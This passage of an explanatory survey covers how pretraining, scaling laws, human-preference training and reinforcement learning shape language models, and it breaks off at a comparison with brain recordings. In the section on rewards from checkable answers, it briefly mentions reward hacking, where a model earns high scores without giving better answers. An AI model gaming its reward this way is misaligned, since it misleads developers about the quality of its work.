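The amount of pretraining text alone does not seem to explain the difference. GloVe's word vectors came from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's training text had only about 3 billion, yet BERT did better. But GloVe supplies only the lowest layer of a network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. Larger versions of BERT lost as much performance on unfamiliar text as smaller ones. RoBERTa lost less, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger and more varied pretraining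 text. They did not include a transformer without pretraining, so some of the advantage over LSTMs could come from the design of the network. The benefit of pretraining may also depend on how the data change. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained transformers less robust than older models.

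A harder test uses examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) noticed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that a MultiNLI premise containing all the words of the hypothesis usually entails it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs in which the premise always contains all the words of the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

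BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it got 0% right. BERT did somewhat better than three older models but was still far below chance on pairs that were not entailments. People recruited online got 76% right and were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair.

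Other researchers had already shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the necessary information but did not use it. Little in MultiNLI required it to. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, and about half of those 261 contain a negation that a model could treat as a special case. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

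*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models could overcome the shortcut without such additions if they were fine-tuned for longer. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The table shows the results after longer fine-tuning.

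| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| Larger BERT | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1% | 77.1% |

This comparison does include the same network without pretraining, which shows no sign of overcoming the shortcut. Tu and colleagues then searched the training data for the source of the improvement. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it (more than McCoy and colleagues counted). They removed examples in order of word overlap, starting with pairs like these. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm.

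The pretrained models had therefore learned from rare counterexamples in the labelled data. Pretraining had not taught them entailment in a form they could apply without such examples. Pretraining also did not consistently improve results on a version of PAWS, whose pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". After training on QQP, which has only 247 counterexamples of this kind, the smaller BERT got 36.1% right with pretraining and 40.6% without. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, so models probably need more examples of them. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the much smaller ELECTRA reached over 97% on PAWS when its training data contained such pairs.

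These results don't explain why pretrained models learn more from a few counterexamples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished between representing a grammatical feature and relying on it. In one of their tasks, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", so a model could learn either rule. The two rules gave opposite answers on the test sentences, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The researchers built 20 such tasks from four grammatical features and five superficial ones, such as length or capital letters. They pretrained RoBERTa-style models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested Facebook's published model, which was trained on roughly 30 billion.

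Even models with little pretraining could learn most of the grammatical features when nothing else distinguished the labels, although two of the four features took about 100 million words. But when a superficial rule worked equally well, models pretrained on up to a billion words usually followed it, except when the rule concerned sentence length. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with some regularity, and it still often followed the superficial one. It was much better at ignoring the word "the" than at ignoring capital letters.

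Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words switched to that rule when such sentences made up between 0.3% and 1% of the training data. The billion-word models needed only 0.1% to 0.3%, and the million-word models never fully switched. These percentages help to explain Tu and colleagues' result. The 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI make up 0.19% of its training data, which could plausibly be enough for a model pretrained on 3.3 billion words, as BERT was, to begin to stop relying on a shortcut. The match is only approximate, because entailment is harder than these artificial tasks.

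The 30-billion-word model was also trained on different kinds of text from the others. Facebook included news and web pages, whereas Warstadt and colleagues trained their own models only on Wikipedia and self-published books. Comparisons among their models, which were trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, avoid this difference and also show that more text made the grammatical rule easier to teach.

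*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) continues this kind of testing for shortcuts, using Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

### The starting point for fine-tuning

Larger BERT models did better even with only 3,600 labelled examples, which a network of that size could easily have memorised. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that a pretrained model avoids this because it starts close to a solution, so that fine-tuning has very little to change. To measure how little, they kept the pretrained parameters θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, z:

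θ = θ₀ + P × z

The matrix P is random and does not change during training. Through P, each of the d numbers in z moves all the model's parameters along one random direction. If z is all zeros, the model is the original pretrained one. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d with which the model reaches 90% of the score it gets from ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

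The larger RoBERTa needed 207 numbers for MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 3,700 training examples, and 774 for QQP, a similar task with about 363,000. The smaller BERT needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP. Storing 207 numbers takes less than a kilobyte, so representing the task requires only a tiny addition to the pretrained parameters.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 training steps. The dimension fell steadily, although the model had no access to those tasks during pretraining. Across published models, larger ones had lower intrinsic dimensions, which may explain why large models do not overfit small datasets. Adjusting 200 numbers can produce far fewer classifiers than adjusting 355 million, so a classifier that fits the training examples is less likely to fit them by chance. Models with lower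 intrinsic dimensions also had smaller gaps between their training and test accuracy.

The 90% target makes the results look more impressive than they are. For a model that can reach 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing already gives 50%, so meeting the target achieves only about three quarters of the improvement from 50% to 85%. The last quarter may require adjusting many more numbers. Searching in random directions is inefficient, though, so the true dimension could be lower than the measured one. A more basic problem is that a low intrinsic dimension may be a result of good representations. If pretraining has already separated favourable from unfavourable reviews internally, a small change will connect that difference to the right label. In that case, intrinsic dimension measures how well pretraining has prepared the model but doesn't explain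 how pretraining produced those representations.

Krishna and colleagues' results give more direct evidence that the starting point itself matters. Without pretraining, ELECTRA scored 50% on PAWS, no better than guessing, even though it was trained on all the labels. When it first learned to detect replaced words in the same sentences, it scored 97.5%. This first stage must have moved the parameters to a point from which gradient descent could learn from the labels. However, some of the failures without pretraining may come from the training settings. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the larger network scored only 31.8% on MultiNLI without pretraining, while Tu and colleagues trained a similar network from scratch to 67.9%.

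### Failures that follow from the objective

If prediction explains what models learn, it should also explain some of their failures. The best-studied case is the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction and can't retrieve it in the other. For example, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may not output "Alice" when asked who Bob's wife is.

A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact uses the correct inverse relation, such as "wife" for "husband". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a model would be wrong to conclude from "every dog is an animal" that every animal is a dog.

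Next-token prediction gives an obvious reason for the failure. The loss on "Alice's husband is Bob" includes the probability of "Bob" given "Alice's husband is", but not the probability of "Alice" given "Bob", because "Bob" comes after "Alice". A masked model sometimes has to predict "Alice" from the rest of the sentence, so it gets that training signal.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) confirmed that the training signal makes the difference. Its simplest dataset has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. The models saw almost all the facts in both directions, which should have taught them that the relations are reversible, but saw 200 facts in only one direction. On the reverse of those 200 facts, models with next-token training scored close to 0%, while masked models scored 100%. On a dataset about fictional celebrities, a masked BERT scored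 86.4%. Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter next-token model from Google, scored 45.0% after further training to restore masked passages. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so that no model had to predict it from the second, accuracy fell to 0% in every case they tested.

The models trained with masking seem to have stored each fact and its reverse separately, rather than in one general record. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal representations of facts and their reverses were far apart. A simple classifier also could not tell the shift from a fact to its reverse apart from the shift to certain other facts. A fact and its reverse could still be connected in a more complicated way.

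Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the failure is less fundamental than it looks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* attributes it to word order and finds no sign that the models misunderstood inverse relations. When training included both orders, the models were almost equally accurate in both directions.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the failure without adding any reversed facts. They first proved why it occurs in a one-layer transformer, simplified so that attention always weighs the name and the relation equally. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, this model gives every possible wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. With 100 couples, its accuracy is therefore 1%, no better than chance. They then added sentences such as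 "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. Many parameter settings fit the enlarged training data, and gradient descent tends towards the one that is simplest in a certain mathematical sense. That setting gives the right wife the highest score.

The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", an idealisation of the regularities researchers have found in word vectors. But the method also worked to some extent in practice, taking a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters from almost no correct reverse answers to as many as 50%.

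As of 2026, the reversal curse still appears when a model learns a new fact in only one direction, though changing the training data or the objective can reduce it. These experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and mostly invented facts, so they do not show how often the largest current systems fail. Ordinary text often states well-known facts in both directions, which should hide the problem. Models also handle reversals much more flexibly when the fact is in the prompt, because they do not have to retrieve it from their parameters.

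The objective should also make a model sensitive to how probable an answer is as ordinary text, even when that is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a model is decoding a simple cipher, and its decoding gives odds of 9 to 1 for the correct word, "lamp", over "lamb". If "lamb" is 20 times as likely in that context, the combined odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong word. A model that could carry out the cipher exactly would rule out "lamb" however likely it was in context. The error should therefore be most common in tasks that a model can do only imperfectly, and should become rarer as the model improves.

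### Which explanations are compatible

Krishna and colleagues found that pretraining on MultiNLI's own text, roughly 11 million words (65 MB), gave about three quarters of the usual improvement on that task. Warstadt and colleagues' models, pretrained on 10 million words, still tended to follow superficial rules. But Krishna and colleagues mostly tested their models on examples from the same source as the labels, where a superficial rule usually works, while Warstadt and colleagues chose examples where it fails. Both results make sense if a few million words are enough to learn useful features, but billions are needed before a model readily relies on the right ones.

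On this view, the explanations describe successive parts of the same process. A model learns more from each text through self-supervised pretraining than it would from a label, even if the number of bits is a bad measure of how much more. Pretraining produces features that many tasks can use, as Saunshi and colleagues' theory predicts for classification. Fine-tuning then has less to change, so a few labelled examples can determine which feature the model should use. Pretraining on more text, and more varied text, makes it more likely that even a few counterexamples are enough.

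The individual explanations are wrong in their strongest forms. Outside knowledge cannot be the main reason for better classification when pretraining on a dataset's own text gives most of the benefit, although it is indispensable for answering factual questions. The reversal curse shows that prediction does not teach a model everything that follows logically from a text. The best test of the combined account would be to evaluate Krishna and colleagues' models on a version of HANS. If the account is right, a model pretrained only on MultiNLI's own sentences should do far worse on this test than one pretrained on billions of words, even where their ordinary test scores are close.

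## Larger models and the return of labels and rewards, 2020 to 2026

BERT and its successors still needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and a model could learn shortcuts from those examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid the need for so many labelled examples. They trained GPT-3, a next-token model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without fine-tuning, but developers continued to use labels. Since 2022, they have added several training stages after pretraining that depend on human judgements, checkable answers or other models.

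### Learning from examples in the prompt

Users of GPT-3 describe the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. A "few-shot" prompt contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. A prompt for sorting film reviews could list reviews with "positive" or "negative" after each and end with a new review. GPT-3 then predicts the next word. Its parameters stay the same, so the examples affect only the representations it computes for this prompt. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning.

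On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it matched or beat fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. On CoQA, GPT-3's F1 score was 81.5% with no examples, compared with GPT-2's 55%. It struggled with some inference tasks and with the Chinese school exams on which the first GPT had set a record. Examples generally helped larger models more than smaller ones.

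Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue for a form of recognition. To predict the next word of an ordinary document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and it can infer the task from a list of examples in the same way. Suppose a prompt lists reviews, each followed by a word. The odds that these words describe opinions start at 1 to 99, and each example is ten times as likely if they do as if they don't. After three examples, the odds are 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1.

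Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text built around such hidden topics. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt, so this ability does not require attention. But web text is much messier, and the experiment does not show that GPT-3 works this way.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI had good reason to expect a larger model to predict better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode tokens and positions. When the amount of text was not a limit, the loss followed a power law:

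L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of text and the amount of computation. With N fixed, a network's depth and width had little effect on the loss.

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND operations. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times as large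 and use 1.9 times as much text. Developers therefore built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. They found that N and D should both grow roughly as C^0.5, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls to a low value just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped lead Kaplan's team to conclude that model size should grow faster than the amount of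 text. Many of the models Kaplan's team trained were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, the quantity Shannon had tried to estimate for English. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with an exponent of 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A to give the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

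DeepMind's Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had only about one token per parameter. Its training took 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Setting D = 20N gives a better use of the same budget:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰

The best model would have about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. The team could afford only one such comparison at full scale. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have since replicated the finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, though the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text.

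Developers now often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. For some newer models, the ratio depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only those active for any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter but 670 per active parameter.

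### Demonstrations and human preferences

A model that predicts web text well does not necessarily do what its users ask. Given "List five ideas for a birthday present", it might list ideas or add four more writing exercises, because a web page could continue either way. OpenAI addressed this by bringing people back into training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps.

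The researchers first had the contractors write good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token. This is supervised learning in which each label is a whole written answer.

Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each answer a score r. The scores imply a probability that a contractor would prefer the first of two answers:

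p(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If the first answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73%. A ranking of four answers contains six such comparisons, so it gives more information than a single choice.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. Training made high-scoring answers more likely. The scores came indirectly from the contractors' rankings, though nobody labelled these answers individually. Those rankings were noisy, since contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

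Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. The kind of label also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of traditional language tasks with written instructions. The resulting models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with a common baseline, while InstructGPT won 73%. The traditional tasks mostly required choosing or extracting an answer, whereas most of OpenAI's customers wanted the model to write something.

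### Rewards from checkable answers

A program that checks answers can also supply rewards, which the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton considers central to animal learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used such rewards to train a pretrained model. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it ran the code on tests. The model received no examples of how to reason, but training still required correct answers and tests.

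The model wrote 16 answers to each question. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

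The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version meant for users, on several thousand demonstrations before reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on selected answers and other material, such as writing, and applied more reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 in the same order, with imitation before reinforcement.

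Human preferences remained part of R1's training, but another model often made the judgements instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged 66,000 pairs of answers, from which a reward model learned what counts as helpful. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without giving better answers.

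| Stage | Training signal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the next token | existing text, mostly written by people |
| Demonstrations | each token of a good answer | contractors or another model |
| Preference rewards | a score for the whole answer | a reward model trained on comparisons by people or models |
| Checkable rewards | whether the result is correct | a program with reference answers or tests |
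| Distillation | a teacher's probabilities for each token | a model already trained on the task |

Later developers have combined these stages in different ways. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement stage used only prompts with answers that a program could check. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses preference rewards from an existing public reward model, without collecting new human labels. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained one model to match their probabilities on answers it had generated itself. Where answers were hard to check, the model judged them itself using written criteria, with few human annotations. Labels have therefore returned, but people directly supply a shrinking share of them.

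### How much computation each stage receives

Published figures show that training after pretraining was cheap until recently.

| Model | Year | Later training, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | more than 10% |

Ouyang and colleagues report that training InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 hours of processor time for the stages after pretraining and 2.66 million for pretraining itself. The 5,000 hours exclude training the R1 models from which DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argued that developers of open models were using too little computation in the later stages, and reported using more than 10% as much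 there as in pretraining.

Pretraining still dominated in these models, but growth had shifted to reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, after which companies turned increasingly to reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, a supplier of training data, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. This is evidence of demand for data, but it does not show how companies divide their computation.

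The same number of operations also takes more chip time in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate long answers one token at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 25% and 12.5%, each operation would take twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning.

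Small experiments suggest that the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With little pretraining, the model produced too few good answers to reinforce. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) likewise found, in a theoretical model, that pretraining should get the largest share, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose and then fell as the budget grew. Neither result gives a reliable percentage for the largest systems.

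### Human text and synthetic text

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Epoch AI, as cited in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), forecasts that developers will exhaust such text between 2026 and 2032.

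DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is vastly more than any child hears and exceeds the 10-trillion estimate. The two figures need not conflict, because DeepSeek also used computer code, scientific papers and other long documents, and "high-quality" has no fixed definition. Developers can also recover text that they previously threw away. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite low-quality web pages, rewarding it for better writing and faithfulness to the original. Good human text is becoming scarce relative to demand, but the shortage has not stopped pretraining.

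Text written by models, called synthetic text, can increase the supply of training text, but it can also make later models worse. *RePro* cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which successive models, each trained on the previous model's output, rapidly degenerated, a problem known as model collapse. Rare knowledge is especially likely to be lost. If each document a model writes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning a fact, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 documents will all omit it. A later model trained only on those documents could not learn the fact.

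Mixing human and synthetic text is less risky than replacing one with the other, but the benefits are uneven. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) finds that models trained on such mixtures improve in three phases as they acquire common and rare knowledge, so a single smooth scaling law may give misleading forecasts for these mixtures.

DeepSeek treats synthetic data as both risky and useful. It removed mass-produced and templated web pages from V4's pretraining data to reduce the risk of model collapse. For V3.2's reinforcement learning, it generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks that require using tools. Synthetic data is safest where a program can check the result, because the developer can discard mistakes before training the next model on them.

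### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Rewards can come from ordinary text as well as from labelled tasks. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning before predicting each token and receives a reward if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict whole segments of text instead of single tokens. Both methods combine self-supervision with reinforcement learning.

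*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) notes that if the model skips the reasoning, this becomes much like ordinary pretraining. The two objectives still differ in how much weight they give unlikely tokens. Raising the true token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers its surprisal by one bit, as does raising the probability from 0.5 to 1. But if a correct prediction earns 1, the expected reward rises by only 0.001 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

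*RLP* (2025) avoids this by rewarding the reduction in surprisal itself:

reward = log₂ p(next token | context, reasoning) − log₂ p(next token | context)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the true token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is one bit. Training with this reward in the last phase of pretraining raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

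These methods have not replaced next-token prediction in DeepSeek's published pipeline. V4's main pretraining still consists of predicting tokens, including some passages rearranged so that the model fills in a missing middle. One likely obstacle is the amount of computation required, since a model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning before every prediction has to generate 100 tokens to learn from one token of the original text. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports a more limited merger of training stages, which takes place after a shared pretraining stage. On puzzles, unified training beat separate stages at small and large budgets, though separate stages were competitive in between.

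### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pretraining seems to have supplied much of what InstructGPT could do. InstructGPT followed instructions about code and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with careful prompting. Reinforcement learning on reasoning might likewise make good answers more frequent without making any new ones possible.

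*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by letting models try each problem many times. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt, 72% with 128 and almost 100% with 1,024. If reinforcement learning raises p to 0.5, the model becomes far more useful, but its result with 1,024 attempts barely changes. This test would therefore reveal a new ability only on problems that the original model almost never solves.

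Models that had only been pretrained produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning made the first attempt more accurate, but it often did not increase the number of problems solved with many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Because a model could guess a numerical answer, the researchers also checked reasoning by hand and used programming problems with tests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found a similar pattern. Its larger models improved steadily on the first attempt while their results with 16 attempts barely changed, though the smallest model's results with 16 attempts improved sharply at first.

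*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this limit comes from the usual training method. When every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. A curriculum can help by starting with problems the model can already solve and building up to harder ones. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then work. The paper reports that a curriculum did allow models to solve problems that the original model could not.

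*Budget Internalization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length improved accuracy within the limit but could reduce the benefit of allowing longer answers later, though most of its experiments used a single training run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning mainly lets models make use of longer answers, and that it takes about 10,000 times more training computation to match the effect of 100 times more computation at answer time. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate thin.

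Part of the dispute depends on what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a poor model would eventually solve every problem. The claim that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. At 1,024 attempts, the evidence supports the claim for many mathematics and programming problems under standard training. It does not show a general limit on what reinforcement learning can teach, because a model that has become reliable at one step can begin to find solutions that depend on several such steps.

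## Language models compared with brain recordings, 2018 to 2026

If people learn language by prediction, as language models do, the brain might encode words and sentences in a similar way. Since about 2018, neuroscientists have tested this by using language models' representations to predict recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening. These predictions are usually more accurate than chance. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the best-known results depend on how the researchers divided their data.

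### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's representations of the same words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, built theirs from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. Every two seconds, the scanner measured about 90,000 small cubes of each person's cortex, called voxels.

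The researchers run the stories through the language model and save each word's representation from one layer, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. Blood oxygen responds to a word several seconds late, so the regression receives the representations from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds before each image, or 3,072 numbers in all. For each voxel, it finds the weights w that minimise:

Σ (y − x · w)² + λ Σ w²

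Here y is the voxel's activity in one image and x is the list of 3,072 numbers for that image. The first sum runs over the images and the second over the weights. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, a regression with 3,072 weights and only 9,189 noisy images would fit much of the noise. This method, called ridge regression, leaves the language model unchanged.

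The researchers then use the weights to predict brain activity for a story they left out of the regression, and calculate the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity for each voxel. The average r over voxels is often called the brain score.

Recordings contain noise that no model could predict, so many studies divide r by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach. If r is 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.32, the model reaches 50% of the ceiling. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 25% of the variance that a perfect model would. A perfect model would explain about 10% of the variance in these recordings.

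The estimated ceiling can also be too low. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, calculated it by predicting each person's recordings from everyone else's. For magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons, this gave a correlation of 0.020, but a language model reached 0.041. Other people's recordings are noisy too, which probably made them worse predictors than the model.

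### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

In the most influential comparison, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 models, from word vectors such as GloVe to recurrent networks and transformers, against three existing sets of brain recordings. One set came from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The researchers used only recordings from places in the brain that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords, and scored each model by its best layer. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-2, the best model overall.

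| Recordings | People | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT-2's score, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, read | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Electrodes | 5 | 52 sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | 8 stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

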